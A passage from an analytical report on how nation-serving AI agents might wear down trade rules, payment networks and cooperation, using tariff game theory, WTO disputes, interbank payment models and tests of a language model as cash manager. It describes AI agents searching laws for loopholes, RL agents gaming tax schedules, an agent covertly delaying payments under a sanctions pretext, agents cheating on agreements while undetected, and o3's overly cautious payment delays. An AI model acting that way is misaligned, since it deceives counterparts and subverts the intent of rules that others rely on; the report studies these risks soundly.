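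The human groups would be the main cost. Suppose H ends below 0.5 in 40% of games played by people and 60% of games played by AI agents. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, researchers would need about 95 games in each group. With six players to a game, each human group would need about 570 people. Most would probably be students, who lack an official's training and career worries, so a smaller set of games with former trade negotiators would be a valuable check.

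The main comparison should give people and AI agents the same number of moves, so the effect of speed needs a separate test. Researchers could let some AI groups change tariffs every simulated day instead of every quarter and see whether H falls faster.

Some of this work could be done without recruiting anyone. Kong and colleagues say they have released their code and settings, so another team could run all six countries with plain prompting, then all six with TACTIC, and compare the total trade, average tariff and combined index. This would show whether six skilled national agents leave the trading system richer or poorer than six less skilled ones, though it would not answer the question about human officials.

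## Could national AI agents wear down trade rules?

The countries in *TradeWar* negotiated without any trade law to bind them. Real governments have agreed to limit their tariffs, because without limits a large country can gain by taxing imports, partly at its suppliers' expense. AI agents could weaken those limits by calculating more exactly which tariffs would benefit their own country at others' expense, or by finding legal loopholes in the rules. Economists can already do much of this calculation with formulas, so the loopholes are probably the greater danger. But governments did the worst recent damage to trade rules by imposing tariffs openly, and there is no public sign that an AI agent chose any of them.

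### How a tariff can make foreigners pay

Suppose country A makes no bicycles and buys 30 million a year from country B at $90 each. A then puts a $20 tariff on each bicycle. B's manufacturers cut their price to $80 to keep some of their customers, so the price in A rises to $100 and imports fall to 20 million. Buyers in A and manufacturers in B each bear $10 of the tariff.

A's government collects $400 million. Its buyers lose $250 million: $200 million from paying $10 more for each of 20 million bicycles, and $50 million from going without the other 10 million. A is therefore $150 million better off. B's manufacturers lose $250 million, so the two countries together are $100 million poorer.

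The tariff that gains a country most is called the *optimum tariff*. As a share of the price foreigners receive, it equals

1 ÷ ε

where ε measures how strongly foreign suppliers respond to price. Here, a 1% fall in the price they receive would cut their supply by 4%, so the optimum tariff is a quarter of $80, or $20. A small country cannot push the world price down at all, so its optimum tariff is zero. If bicycles still cost $90 on the world market after the $20 tariff, A's own buyers would pay all of it, and A would lose $200 million.

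Now suppose B buys cameras from A, at the same prices and in the same quantities, and can also impose a $20 tariff. The table gives the results in millions of dollars.

| | B has no tariff | B has a $20 tariff |
|---|---|---|
| A has no tariff | A 0, B 0 | A −250, B +150 |
| A has a $20 tariff | A +150, B −250 | A −100, B −100 |

Each country does better with a tariff whatever the other does, and both end up worse off than under free trade.

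Harry Johnson's *Optimum Tariffs and Retaliation* (1953) showed that a country can sometimes gain from a tariff war even after the other country retaliates. Suppose the camera trade is half as large, at the same prices. B's tariff then costs A only $125 million and earns B $75 million, so a tariff war leaves A $25 million better off and B $175 million worse off. An agent that served A would still start the war even if it foresaw B's retaliation perfectly.

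B could deter A by threatening a $40 tariff. That would leave B no better off in the camera trade than it would be with no tariff, but it would cost A $200 million, more than the $150 million A gains from its own tariff. The threat works only if A believes that B will give up a $75 million gain to carry it out. A would not believe the threat if B's agent always picked the most profitable tariff at the time.

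### What trade agreements are worth

*An Economic Theory of GATT* (Bagwell and Staiger, 1997) explains the postwar trade rules as a way out of this trap. In its model, governments can have political aims, such as protecting a favoured industry, as well as economic ones. The model shows how two principles of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade can together produce an efficient agreement.

Reciprocity means that countries exchange tariff cuts of similar value. If each country's imports grow by the same amount, the price of one country's exports relative to the other's need not change. Neither government can then use its tariff to shift costs abroad, so each has to judge its tariff by the effects at home. This is close to what Korinek called benign neglect of world prices.

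Nondiscrimination means charging the same tariff on the same product from every member. Without it, two countries could make a deal that took sales from a third, as the agents in *TradeWar* could. Bagwell and Staiger found that reciprocity produces efficient agreements only if countries also follow this principle. Preferential deals undermine this result, except for customs unions between sufficiently similar partners.

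Ossa (2014), in *Trade Wars and Trade Talks with Data*, estimated what would happen if governments abandoned this cooperation. In his model, governments use tariffs to push down import prices, draw profitable industries home and please politically influential ones. A country that acted alone would impose tariffs of about 62%, raising its own welfare by 1.9% on average and lowering other countries' welfare by 0.7%. If every country did the same, tariffs would average 63% and every country's welfare would fall, by an average of 2.9%.

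The tariffs barely change between the two cases because, as in the bicycle example, a country's best tariff depends little on what others charge. No country gains from Ossa's world trade war, so the winners Johnson described may be rare when every country raises tariffs at once. Ossa also found that further trade talks could raise welfare by only 0.5%. On these estimates, governments have far more to lose from a breakdown in cooperation than to gain from new agreements. The loss from a trade war is also much larger than the few hundredths of a percent that Obstfeld and Rogoff found for uncoordinated monetary policy, although the two models measure welfare differently.

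These figures come from a model and are untested in practice, since no government has imposed a 62% tariff on all imports. But they suggest that large countries have a great deal of market power they don't use.

### Retaliation in the 1930s

In June 1930 the United States adopted the Smoot-Hawley tariff, more than a year before the currency crisis led countries on the gold standard to add trade controls of their own. *The Smoot-Hawley Trade War* (Mitchener, O'Rourke and Wandschneider, 2022) measures how other countries responded. It assembles quarterly figures for trade between 99 countries and uses a gravity model, which estimates how much two countries would normally trade based on factors such as their size and the distance between them. This helps separate the effects of retaliation from the general collapse of trade in the Depression.

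American exports fell by 28 to 32% to countries that retaliated and by 15 to 22% to countries that only protested. An agent that predicted foreign reactions from announced tariffs alone would have missed the second loss.

Mitchener and colleagues estimate that retaliation reduced the retaliating countries' gains from trade by 8 to 16%. This is a share of the benefit they got from trading, not of their national income.

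The retaliating countries also seem to have targeted their tariffs effectively. Many had promised to treat American goods no worse than anyone else's, yet the most important American exports to their markets suffered most. A government can target one country without naming it by raising tariffs on the products that country sells. Officials in the 1930s did this with paper records, and an AI agent with modern customs data could do it for thousands of products.

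### Trade rules in late 2026

A country that thinks another has broken the rules of the World Trade Organization (WTO) can ask for a panel of experts to decide. The loser may appeal to the Appellate Body, but since December 2019 that body has had too few members to hear appeals, because the United States blocks new appointments. A government that loses can therefore keep the ruling from taking effect by appealing "into the void".

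On 24 November 2026 Colombia, on behalf of 132 members, proposed for the 102nd time to start filling the vacancies on the Appellate Body, according to the WTO's *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States* (2026). The United States refused again. It says the Appellate Body created obligations that members never agreed to, and it has listed 56 examples from 2000 to 2019.

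Other members have built a substitute, an interim arrangement that began in 2020, under which they promise to take appeals against one another to arbitrators. Cambodia's entry in September 2026 brought it to 62 members with 60.4% of world trade, according to The Brussels Times' *EU welcomes Cambodia to WTO arbitration scheme* (2026). They include the European Union, China, Japan and Brazil, but not the United States. The arrangement is evidence that governments can repair part of a public good without the country that used to lead it.

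American tariffs have tested trade rules most severely. In February 2025 President Trump announced tariffs on Canada, Mexico and China, and in April on nearly every other trading partner. He relied on a 1977 law that lets a president "regulate" imports in an emergency. The rates ranged from a 10% baseline to 145% on some Chinese goods, according to the American Society of International Law.

On 20 February 2026 the Supreme Court ruled that the law does not authorise tariffs. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Rules Against Tariffs* (2026) explains that no president before 2025 had used the law to impose them. Lower courts had already ruled the same way but paused their decisions during the appeals, so the tariffs stayed in force for about a year without a legal basis.

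The administration then turned to other laws. It imposed a temporary 10% tariff, and as that expired in July it announced new double-digit tariffs on dozens of countries, according to WTOP News' *Trump imposes double-digit tariffs on dozens of countries* (2026). It now gave forced labour as the reason. China Daily's *Trump administration to impose new tariffs of 10 to 12.5 percent* (2026) put the number of countries at over 60, while Seth (2026), in *Liberation Day 2.0?*, counted more than 50 and expected a smaller global shock than in 2025.

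In late November the American trade office found that excess manufacturing capacity in 14 economies was "unreasonable" and harmed American commerce, and it published a report on each economy (USTR, 2026). *USTR Proposes Section 301 Capacity Tariffs on 14 Economies* (Newsroom America, 2026) lists the draft tariff ceilings, none of which is in effect yet.

| Economy | Draft ceiling | With a new trade agreement |
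|---|---|---|
| Vietnam | 35% | 20% |
| India | 25% | 17% |
| Singapore | 20% | 10% |
| China | 20%, less on listed goods | – |
| Bangladesh, Cambodia, Indonesia, Malaysia, Thailand | 18% | – |
| EU, Japan, South Korea, Switzerland, Taiwan | 15%, reflecting existing deals | – |

Tariff rates that differ by country, with discounts for countries that sign a separate deal, are far from the nondiscrimination in Bagwell and Staiger's theory. Brazil has challenged two earlier American tariffs, of 25% and 12.5%, as breaches of WTO rules. The United States rejected Brazil's first request for a panel. It cannot by itself block a second request, but it could still appeal any ruling it lost.

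Efforts to repair the rules are moving slowly. WTO members are discussing reform in four groups, on decision-making, development, fair competition and the organization's basic purpose. In October they still disagreed on whether to reopen existing rules, according to the WTO (2026). Norway's ambassador, Petter Ølberg, said of the negotiations, "Are we stuck? Yes. Are we frustrated? Yes", according to Trade β Blog's *WTO members regroup in struggle to revive negotiations after long hiatus* (2026). On 30 November the Director-General said that members had not resumed substantive negotiations in any area, according to the WTO's *Director-General urges members to turn engagement into results ahead of next Ministerial* (2026). The next conference of trade ministers is in 2028. The chair of the talks on fishing subsidies was more hopeful, and wants to begin negotiating a text early in 2027.

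The value of world goods trade grew by 15% in the first half of 2026 compared with a year earlier, according to WTO estimates in Agence Kampuchea Presse's *Cambodia Among Top Five LDC Traders in First Half* (2026). Higher prices can raise that figure without any more goods crossing borders, and firms may keep trading for years under rules they no longer trust. Still, anyone who claims that AI agents would destroy world trade by weakening the rules has to explain why trade has not collapsed over the past two years.

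### Would better calculation mean higher tariffs?

Computing a selfish tariff is no longer difficult. The economist Lashkaripour derived formulas that give every country's tariff in a global trade war, and the cost of that war, within seconds, while older methods could take hours. The formulas need only data on trade and production, each industry's profit margins, and estimates of how its buyers respond to prices.

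Governments have not fully used such methods, even when they wanted high tariffs. In April 2025 the US trade office published the formula behind its country-specific rates. In effect, it divided the US trade deficit with each country by US imports from that country and halved the result, with a minimum of 10%. For China this gave 34%. The office designed the formula to balance trade with each country rather than to raise national income. An agent with the same goal would have reached similar numbers.

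An agent told to maximise national income would have chosen different tariffs, but not necessarily lower ones. The tariffs Ossa calculates for a country acting selfishly are well above every ceiling in the November proposals. Whether the agent recommended tariffs that high would depend on how much retaliation it expected, and on whether its country was one of those that Johnson found could gain from a tariff war despite retaliation.

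An agent could add something new in the details of tariff policy. The international customs system has more than 5,000 product groups, and the optimum tariff differs for each. An agent could estimate which suppliers would cut their prices rather than lose the market. It could also pick products for retaliation whose makers have political influence in the other country. Both would make tariffs more profitable or more effective, so governments would probably use them more often.

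Precision could also calm a dispute. WTO rules limit authorised retaliation to the harm a country has suffered, but each government has reason to exaggerate that harm. Suppose a dispute begins with $100 million of damage, and each side in turn retaliates for 10% more than it suffered. After ten rounds, the damage per round reaches $259 million, compared with $35 million if each side retaliates for 10% less. Agents that worked from shared data might keep retaliation shrinking. If each side's agent instead used a private model tuned to that side's claims, retaliation would tend to grow without either government thinking it was escalating.

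### Searching the rules for gaps

Governments were finding ways around trade rules long before AI. In 1904 Germany agreed to a lower tariff on large brown or dappled cattle that were raised at least 300 metres above sea level and grazed above 800 metres for at least a month each year. The text named no country, but Swiss cattle qualified and cattle from flat countries did not. The tariff kept to the wording of Germany's promises of equal treatment but defeated their purpose.

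The American emergency tariffs came from a bolder search of the same kind, in domestic law. Government lawyers argued that the word "regulate" in a 48-year-old law included a power to tax. The Supreme Court rejected this argument, but the tariffs had significant effects before it ruled.

In *The Coming AI Hackers*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2021) argued that AI would make such searches far easier. He uses "hack" for any trick that follows a system's rules but subverts their intent, so exploiting a tax loophole counts as much as exploiting a software flaw. An AI system could search a whole tax code for hacks and might find some that people would not consider, partly because it does not share their unstated sense of what the rules are for. Schneier expects defenders to use the same tools, but he points out that a software company can fix a flaw within days, while a legislature may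 take years.

Experiments with simulated taxes support the basic idea. In *The AI Economist* (Zheng et al., 2022), reinforcement-learning agents gathered materials, built houses and paid income tax. Under some tax schedules, they learned to alternate between high and low incomes, which reduced their average tax. The agents were rewarded for doing well after tax and had no instruction to avoid it.

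In *Detecting Tax Evasion*, Hemberg and colleagues (2016) set two programs against each other. One evolved chains of transactions between partnerships to hide taxable gains, and the other evolved rules for choosing which transactions to audit. The first program could find a known abusive scheme. As the audit rules got better at catching one scheme, others replaced it, and the two programs kept adapting to each other without reaching a stable outcome.

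Both experiments used small sets of formal rules with an exact score, and neither involved trade law. Treaties are vaguer, and a trade measure succeeds only if officials, courts and foreign governments let it stand. The experiments show that a narrow goal is enough to make a program look for loopholes, but they are weak evidence of how well this would work on WTO law. They also used much simpler programs than today's language models, which can read legal texts directly.

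An agent assigned to protect a country's steelmakers could look for several ways to limit imports. WTO rules allow exceptions for health, the environment and national security. Customs officers decide which category a product belongs to, and tariffs differ by category. Safety standards and licensing rules can raise the cost of imports without a tariff.

Trade law offers some protection against such measures. A country may bring a *non-violation complaint* if another member's lawful measure cancels a benefit that the complaining country had reason to expect from an agreement. Few of these complaints have succeeded, and a country that wins can obtain compensation but cannot force the other member to withdraw the measure.

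The number of measures could be a bigger problem than their cleverness. Brazil's case against the United States is the 646th since the WTO opened in 1995, so members have brought about 20 a year. If agents helped ten governments devise five questionable measures each per year, and their trading partners challenged all of them, the WTO would receive another 50 cases a year. Most of the measures would stay in force while panels heard the cases.

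This danger is greatest for governments that want to appear law-abiding. A government willing to break its commitments openly has less use for a loophole, as the American tariffs show. A country with a clever agent might even do less damage if it chose a narrow, defensible measure over a broad tariff. But other countries may not agree once they realise what the measure does.

### What small countries could gain

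Small countries have the most to gain from trade rules, since they gain nothing from their own tariffs and cannot win a trade war. They also have the most trouble using the rules. WTO cases require expensive lawyers and economists, and in the organization's first 25 years only one of the least developed countries, Bangladesh, brought one. An AI agent that could draft a complaint, find precedents and estimate losses would lower the cost considerably, even if people still argued the case.

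AI agents could also help with monitoring. Members must tell the WTO about subsidies, new product standards and many other measures, and the reform talks have discussed how well they do so. Small delegations cannot attend every meeting or read every notice. An agent could read all the notices, compare them with customs data and warn a government if, for example, a new packaging rule will shut out its fruit exporters. Agents can also help a government detect loopholes that other countries' agents have found.

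Governments could also test rules before adopting them. *Shelter Check* (2022), by the legal scholar Andrew Blair-Stanek and two computer scientists, proposes a system that would search tax bills for avoidance schemes before they pass. Trade negotiators could likewise give a draft agreement to several agents and ask each to find ways around it.

This works better for new agreements than for old ones. A parliament can close a tax loophole by majority vote, but WTO members normally change their rules by consensus, so a country that profits from a gap can keep it open. The 132 members that want to restore appeals have failed to do so in 102 attempts. If both sides found gaps faster, whoever is exploiting the existing text would therefore benefit more.

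Better legal help from AI agents would not give small countries more power to enforce a trade ruling. Antigua and Barbuda won a case against American limits on online gambling, and in 2007 arbitrators allowed it to retaliate by up to $21 million a year. That was too little to change American policy, and more than a decade later Antigua was still asking for a settlement. Agents might help such countries more by finding others with the same complaint, since several small markets that retaliate together are harder to ignore than one.

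## Could they split or clog international payment systems?

A country can hardly trade if its banks cannot send or receive payments abroad. International payment systems can split into rival networks if governments withdraw to protect themselves from one another, or clog if each bank waits for the others to pay first. Splitting is probably the greater danger if AI agents serve single nations, because a central bank can unclog the system it runs, but nobody can order governments to stay in a shared network. Concern about splitting rests on theory and the history of sanctions, while concern about clogging rests on game theory and small simulations.

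### How money crosses a border

Suppose an importer in Nairobi owes a supplier in Hanoi $50,000. Their banks hold no accounts with each other, but each has a dollar account at a large bank in New York, called its *correspondent bank*.

1. The importer's bank takes the money from her account and sends its correspondent a message asking it to pay.
2. The correspondent checks the payment against sanctions lists and deducts $50,000 from the Nairobi bank's account.
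3. It pays the Hanoi bank's correspondent through Fedwire, the Federal Reserve's settlement system. This step is final.
4. The second correspondent credits the Hanoi bank's account and sends a message to say so, and the Hanoi bank credits the supplier.

Most such messages travel through SWIFT, a Belgium-based cooperative of banks that connects more than 11,000 institutions. Because SWIFT never holds the money, a government can shut out a foreign bank by blocking its messages or by closing its dollar accounts.

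A network of 100 banks connects 4,950 pairs of banks. One more bank adds 100 pairs, each of which also benefits an existing member. The newcomer considers only its own benefit when it decides whether to join, and a departing bank ignores what the others lose. Banks also prefer a correspondent that many other banks already use, so payments concentrate in a few correspondents.

### From hub to weapon

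In *Weaponized interdependence*, Farrell and Newman (2019) explain how governments exploit such hubs. A state with authority over a hub can read what passes through it (the panopticon effect) or deny adversaries access to it (the chokepoint effect). SWIFT is one of their two main cases. After the September 2001 attacks, the United States used SWIFT data to find organisations that funded terrorism, and in 2012 it and Europe forced SWIFT to cut off Iranian banks, as Lawfare recounts. The European Union had several Russian banks removed in 2022.

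Both effects depend on a government knowing where to look. AI agents would presumably help most with the first, because they could search far more payment records than human analysts can.

Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2026), in *A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation*, model what happens when other countries see the threat coming. Governments move first. Each can subsidise a payment system at home or restrict its banks' use of the dominant country's system. The dominant country then makes every foreign bank an offer: do as we ask, or lose access. The most it can extract is

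value with access − value without access

The dominant country wants this gap to be wide. The target keeps only the second term, so its government wants a good system at home, even if having one means using the better foreign system less.

In an example with invented numbers, ten countries can use a payment network that an eleventh country runs. A country that uses it gains 1 for each of the other nine that also uses it. A country's own payment system is worth 5 if all its payments go through it, but only 2 if it has been neglected because most payments have moved to the network.

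| Situation | Each of the ten gets | The operator gets |
|---|---|---|
| All use the network, no demands | 9 | 0 |
| All use it, operator takes the whole gap | 2 | 70 |
| All rely on their own systems | 5 | 0 |
| All use it, operator never takes more than 2 from each | 7 | 20 |

A country that expects to end up with 2 will choose its own system and get 5. That is sensible for each country, but all ten would have had 9 each in a network without threats. Each departure also makes the network less valuable to the countries that remain. Once five have left, the other five gain only 4 each from the network, so they would do better to leave even if the operator demanded nothing. If the operator takes 2 from each country, the rest would do better to leave after only three departures.

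In Clayton and colleagues' simplest model, too, every country cuts itself off completely, and all would have been better off with neither threats nor protection. They call this an extreme case, and their general model produces only a tendency towards fragmentation. Both models assume a single dominant country.

The last row of the table shows why a powerful country might accept limits on its own power. In the model, a dominant country gains by credibly promising to take only a small share, because other countries then keep using its network. Clayton and colleagues interpret the international organisations that the United States helped to build as promises of this kind. Unlike Kindleberger's leading country, which paid to keep the system stable, the dominant country in this model limits its demands so that it can continue to make them.

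### When a second supplier is worth having

Complete withdrawal is rarely the best protection, because a dominant supplier's power rises steeply as its share approaches 100%. Suppose buyers can substitute one supplier for another with a constant elasticity ε, as Clayton and colleagues assume when they measure power. Losing a supplier with a share s of the market then multiplies the cost of the service by

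(1 ÷ (1 − s)) raised to the power 1 ÷ (ε − 1)

With an illustrative ε of 3, the results are:

| Dominant supplier's share | Cost after losing that supplier (1 = before) |
|---|---|
| 40% | 1.3 |
| 50% | 1.4 |
| 85% | 2.6 |
| 95% | 4.5 |

Cutting the share of payments that a country sends through one system from 95% to 85% nearly halves the cost of being excluded from it, whereas going from 50% to 40% hardly changes that cost. A country that depends heavily on one system can therefore become much safer by moving a tenth of its payments to a second, while still sending most of them through the first. Clayton and colleagues find that the United States and its allies often supply more than 80 or 90% of the financial services that a country buys from abroad, so many countries could greatly reduce the cost of losing those services by shifting a small share to other suppliers. China's power, by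 contrast, comes almost entirely from manufacturing.

The calculation depends on the second system working when a country needs it. A backup that relies on American correspondent banks, or on SWIFT for its messages, may fail along with the system it is meant to replace.

### The alternatives now on offer

Several alternatives exist, and they do different jobs.

| System | What it does | Who is behind it |
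|---|---|---|
| SWIFT | Carries payment messages | A cooperative of banks, under Belgian law |
| CIPS | Clears and settles payments in yuan | China, since 2015 |
| mBridge | Settles payments in central banks' digital currencies on a shared platform | China, Hong Kong, Thailand, the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia |
| Project Agorá | Prototype for settling payments in several currencies on a shared platform | Eight central banks and more than 40 financial institutions |

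Many banks reach CIPS, China's cross-border payment system, through SWIFT messages, so it is less of a substitute for SWIFT than people often suppose. The Bank for International Settlements helped develop mBridge, a platform for cross-border payments in central bank digital currencies, and handed it over to the member central banks in October 2024.

Agorá, the newest, puts commercial banks' deposits and central banks' reserves on one platform as digital tokens, so that every part of a payment settles at the same moment or none does. In July 2026, 28 institutions used it to move real money for the first time, about 800,000 Swiss francs in 30 transactions, according to the BIS. A payment took about 80 seconds on average from initiation to settlement. One employee prepared each instruction, another checked it, and banks entered the converted amounts by hand. The test shows that the method works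 on a very small scale, and the BIS describes Agorá as a prototype.

Agorá could make the existing network faster without extending it. The central banks that the BIS named in May 2026 include those of Britain, France, Japan, South Korea, Mexico and Switzerland, along with the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. None of them was among mBridge's five full members when the BIS left. If both projects grow, banks may be well connected within their own group but poorly connected to the other.

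OMFIF found that more reserve managers intend to cut their dollar holdings over the next ten years than to raise them. Plans that far ahead are weak evidence of what they will sell, and companies could keep paying in dollars even if central banks held fewer. There is no sign that AI prompted these changes, and sanctions, tariffs and slow payments are enough to explain them.

### What national agents would add to the split

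Everything in this part is inference, since Clayton and colleagues did not model AI agents.

An agent that served the dominant country could estimate how much it could demand of each foreign bank before the bank preferred to be excluded from the payment system. Officials know this limit only roughly and have often stopped short of it. The agent could push much closer to the limit, which would give other countries less reason to stay. Whether it did so would depend on its time horizon. In the ten-country example, an agent scored on this year's gains would take 7 from each country, while one scored over a decade might take only 2.

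Better calculation looks more helpful for the countries under threat. Clayton and colleagues' results imply that a few well-chosen second suppliers provide most of the protection, and an agent with good trade and payments data could find them. Officials who cannot tell which dependencies matter may protect everything, which would harm the network much more. But an agent that served one country would still ignore the harm that country's withdrawal did to the remaining members.

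It also matters whether the agent serves a bank or a state. In a follow-up paper, Clayton and colleagues explain why a powerful country may prefer to pressure private companies. A bank weighs only its own cost of complying, which can be far below what its compliance is worth to the country making the demand. Suppose a foreign government asks a bank to drop a customer who earns the bank $1 million a year. If refusing would lose it a dollar account worth $50 million, the bank will agree, even if its own country loses $200 million as a result. An agent advising the whole country would count that loss, so it would resist more of these demands or look for a way out of the network sooner.

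Speed would matter less here than in currency markets, because a new payment system takes years to build. Moving payments between existing systems is much quicker, so fast agents would have more opportunity to cause a sudden shift in a world with several working networks than in today's concentrated system.

### Why banks wait for one another

Banks once added up what they owed one another and settled the difference at the end of the day, so one bank's failure could undo everyone's payments. From the 1980s, central banks introduced *real-time gross settlement*, in which each payment settles individually and immediately. This made payments safer but created a risk of clogging, because banks now need money at hand for every payment. They can borrow it from the central bank during the day or wait to use the money from other banks' payments.

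The economists Morten Bech and Rodney Garratt modeled this choice as a game in 2003, and Bech (2008) gives a simple version in *Intraday Liquidity Management*. Two banks each have to pay the other $1 today, in the morning or the afternoon. To borrow the dollar, a bank must tie up securities as collateral, which costs C per half-day. Paying late annoys the customer, which costs D.

If both pay in the morning, each borrows for half a day and bears C. If only one does, no money comes in to repay its loan at noon, so it borrows for the whole day and bears 2C. The bank that waited can pay with the money it has received, so it bears only D. If both wait, each bears D for the delay and still has to borrow in the afternoon, for a total of C + D. Let C be 3 and D be 1:

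| | Bank B pays in the morning | Bank B pays in the afternoon |
|---|---|---|
| **Bank A pays in the morning** | A 3, B 3 | A 6, B 1 |
| **Bank A pays in the afternoon** | A 1, B 6 | A 4, B 4 |

These are costs, so lower is better. Bank A saves by waiting, whether B pays in the morning (1 instead of 3) or waits (4 instead of 6), and the same is true of B. Both therefore wait and bear a cost of 4 each, when they would have borne 3 each if both had paid in the morning. If delay costs more than collateral, for example with C at 1 and D at 3, each bank prefers to pay in the morning whatever the other does.

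With many banks, the shift from one kind of behaviour to the other can be abrupt. *A competitive multi-agent model of interbank payment systems* (Galbiati and Soramäki, 2007) simulated banks that kept adjusting their funds to minimise their own costs. The banks' demand for credit followed an S-shaped curve as the cost of credit changed relative to the cost of delay. On the steep part of such a curve, a small change in relative costs produces a large change in the money available.

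Central banks have several ways to speed up payments. They can accept more kinds of collateral, which lowers C. When Bech wrote, British banks had to send half the value of their payments by noon, on average, and three quarters by 2:30 p.m., and the Swiss central bank charged more for late payments. A system can also cancel matching payments against each other. If it does so in the morning, two banks that both pay early need no collateral and bear no cost. A bank that expects the other to pay early then gains nothing by waiting.

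Banks also deal with each other every day. If A waits while B pays, A saves 2 today, but B may respond by paying late from then on, which costs A an extra 1 every day. If B does so, A gains nothing by waiting as long as it gives tomorrow's costs at least two thirds of the weight of today's. The general threshold is (C − D) ÷ C. Any sensible bank gives tomorrow far more weight than that. Two selfish agents could therefore keep payments flowing if they remembered each other's conduct and cared about more than a single day.

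### What the first payment agents did

The best-known experiment with learning agents left out that memory. *Estimating Policy Functions in Payments Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Castro, Desai and colleagues, 2021) trained two programs at the Bank of Canada to act as banks, each with no information that the other existed. Each morning, each program chose how much of its collateral to turn into liquidity, the money available for payments, and then paid as much as it could every hour. It was scored on three costs per dollar: 0.1 for morning liquidity, 0.2 for each period of delay, and 0.4 for emergency borrowing at the end of the day.

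The first test had only two periods and a known solution. Bank A owed nothing in the first period and 0.15 in the second, as a share of its collateral. Bank B owed 0.15 and then 0.05. B needed to set aside the full 0.20 because it could expect no incoming money in time to cover its payments. A didn't need to set anything aside, since B's first payment would cover what A owed. Over 50 rounds of training, both programs came close to these amounts.

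The second test used 380 days of payments between two real Canadian banks, divided into 12 hourly periods. Both programs began by setting aside about half their collateral and learned to use less, but neither settled on a single amount, probably because each was adapting to the other.

Castro and colleagues had made delay more expensive than liquidity, so this was not the trap in Bech's table. They then tried other delay costs, from 0.01 to 0.3. When delay cost less than liquidity, the bank with fewer payments to make learned to set aside less money and wait for the other bank's payments. Nobody had told it to exploit the other bank, or that another bank existed. But each day was a separate round, and the programs saw only their own payments and funds, so they could not learn that waiting today might bring retaliation tomorrow.

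Aldasoro and Desai (2025), in *AI agents for cash management in payment systems*, tested OpenAI's o3, a language model that is now old. They asked it to imagine that it was a bank's cash manager and gave it three problems, ten times each.

| Problem | o3's usual answer | Runs with that answer |
|---|---|---|
| $10 available, two $1 payments waiting, a possible urgent $10 payment next period | Delay both small payments | 10 of 10 |
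| $10 available, payments of $1 and $2 waiting, a 90% chance of receiving $2, a 50% chance of an urgent $10 payment | Send only the $1 | 9 of 10 |
| How much money to set aside for three periods, with incoming payments 99% likely | $5, enough for the first payment | 8 of 10 |

Aldasoro and Desai conclude that general-purpose models could take over routine cash management. The answers were consistent, but the second, to send the $1 payment instead of the $2 payment, was a mistake. They also say this choice was not fully optimal. If the expected $2 arrives, the bank can send either payment and still have $10. If it doesn't arrive, the bank will be short of $10 either way. Sending the $1 therefore carries the same risk and gets less done.

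The caution in the first answer could be a bigger problem for the system. With the chance of the urgent payment lowered to 0.5%, o3 still delayed the small payments in all ten runs. The prompt didn't give the costs of delay, but at those odds waiting is worthwhile only if delaying an urgent dollar costs at least 40 times as much as delaying an ordinary one. At 0.1%, it would have to cost at least 200 times as much, and o3 still delayed the small payments in seven of ten runs.

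A single cautious bank does little harm, but if every bank used a similar agent, each would hold back small payments that the others were counting on. The 99% in the third problem would then be wrong, because it holds only if other banks pay on time. Aldasoro and Desai tested one agent at a time and left interaction between agents to later work. *Strategic Interactions of AI Agents in Payment Systems* (Danisman, Desai and colleagues, 2026) begins that work. The IMF's *How Agentic AI Will Reshape Payments* (2026) also expects that agents could change the flow of liquidity during the day by optimising when payments are made, and that the results will depend on institutional design as much as on technology.

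### If the agents served states

No experiment has put agents that serve states into this game, but its costs suggest what would change.

If one agent managed payments for all of a country's banks, it would have no reason to make them wait for one another, since a delay that helped one of its banks would hurt another. Clogging inside the country should therefore ease. But the agent would still gain by waiting for payments from foreign banks before sending its own. It might also tolerate longer delays than a bank would if most of the recipients it annoyed were abroad.

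The country that issues the currency has little reason to delay payment. The Federal Reserve can create dollars, so C is close to zero for an American state agent, which would pay in the morning whatever others did. Kenya's central bank cannot create dollars, so its agent, with C at 3 and D at 1, would wait for the American payment and then pass the money on, at a cost of 1. Payments would keep moving, but only as long as the issuer kept paying first.

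An agent that served the issuer might exploit that dependence. It could delay a country's payments by a few hours without excluding anyone, and describe the delay as a sanctions check. Deliberate delays would be much harder to prove than a ban, and banks that could no longer rely on incoming payments arriving on time would have to set aside more of their own money. A country that faced such delays often enough would have good reason to move to another network.

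## What could stop national AI agents from wearing down shared institutions?

Fear of retaliation can restrain even a purely selfish agent if others discover its cheating soon enough. But a country whose payments arrive a few hours late can rarely prove that another country delayed them on purpose, which weakens the threat. Binding agreements work better than threats in simulations, where software enforces them, but governments have no such enforcer. Their best options are probably fast monitoring, slow retaliation, and deals that put little at risk at any one time.

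### How long can cheating stay hidden?

Suppose two countries have promised not to push their currencies down, and each has an AI agent that decides every day whether to comply. Each country gets 3 points a day while both comply. If one cheats while the other complies, the cheater gets 5 and the other gets 0. If both cheat, each gets 1. Once a country discovers that the other has cheated, it never complies again.

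The *discount factor*, δ, is the value an agent places on a payoff tomorrow relative to the same payoff today. Complying forever is worth

3 + 3δ + 3δ² + … = 3 ÷ (1 − δ)

If the victim needs k days to discover the cheating, the cheat gets 5 a day for k days and 1 a day after that, which is worth

[5 × (1 − δᵏ) + 1 × δᵏ] ÷ (1 − δ)

Complying is at least as good if 3 ≥ 5 − 4δᵏ, or

δᵏ ≥ (5 − 3) ÷ (5 − 1) = 0.5

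| Discount factor per day | Value today of 1 received in a year | Cheating pays if it stays hidden for |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.03 | 69 days |
| 0.995 | 0.16 | 139 days |
| 0.999 | 0.69 | 693 days |

A minister a few months from an election might want a very impatient agent, such as one with a daily discount factor of 0.99. That agent would cheat if its rivals needed 90 days to notice an intervention, but it would comply if they had software that compared trade, reserve and market data every day and could notice in ten days.

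Faster monitoring can also do harm if it makes mistakes. Suppose a monitor has a 1% chance each day of reporting cheating that never happened, and the agents retaliate automatically. The first false alarm comes after about 100 days on average and ends cooperation for good. With δ at 0.99, the average value of the agreement falls from 3 a day to 2, which halves the gain from cooperating. Deterrence also weakens, because an agent that expects cooperation to end by accident has less to lose by cheating. This has the same effect as multiplying δ by 0.99, which cuts the limit from 69 days to 35.

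A milder automatic rule doesn't solve this. Under tit for tat, each agent copies what the other seemed to do the day before. After one false alarm, A punishes B, B punishes A for the punishment, and they keep taking turns punishing each other until another error interrupts the cycle. Over a long enough period, both agents comply at the same time on only a quarter of days, however rare the errors are, and each averages a payoff of 2.25 a day.

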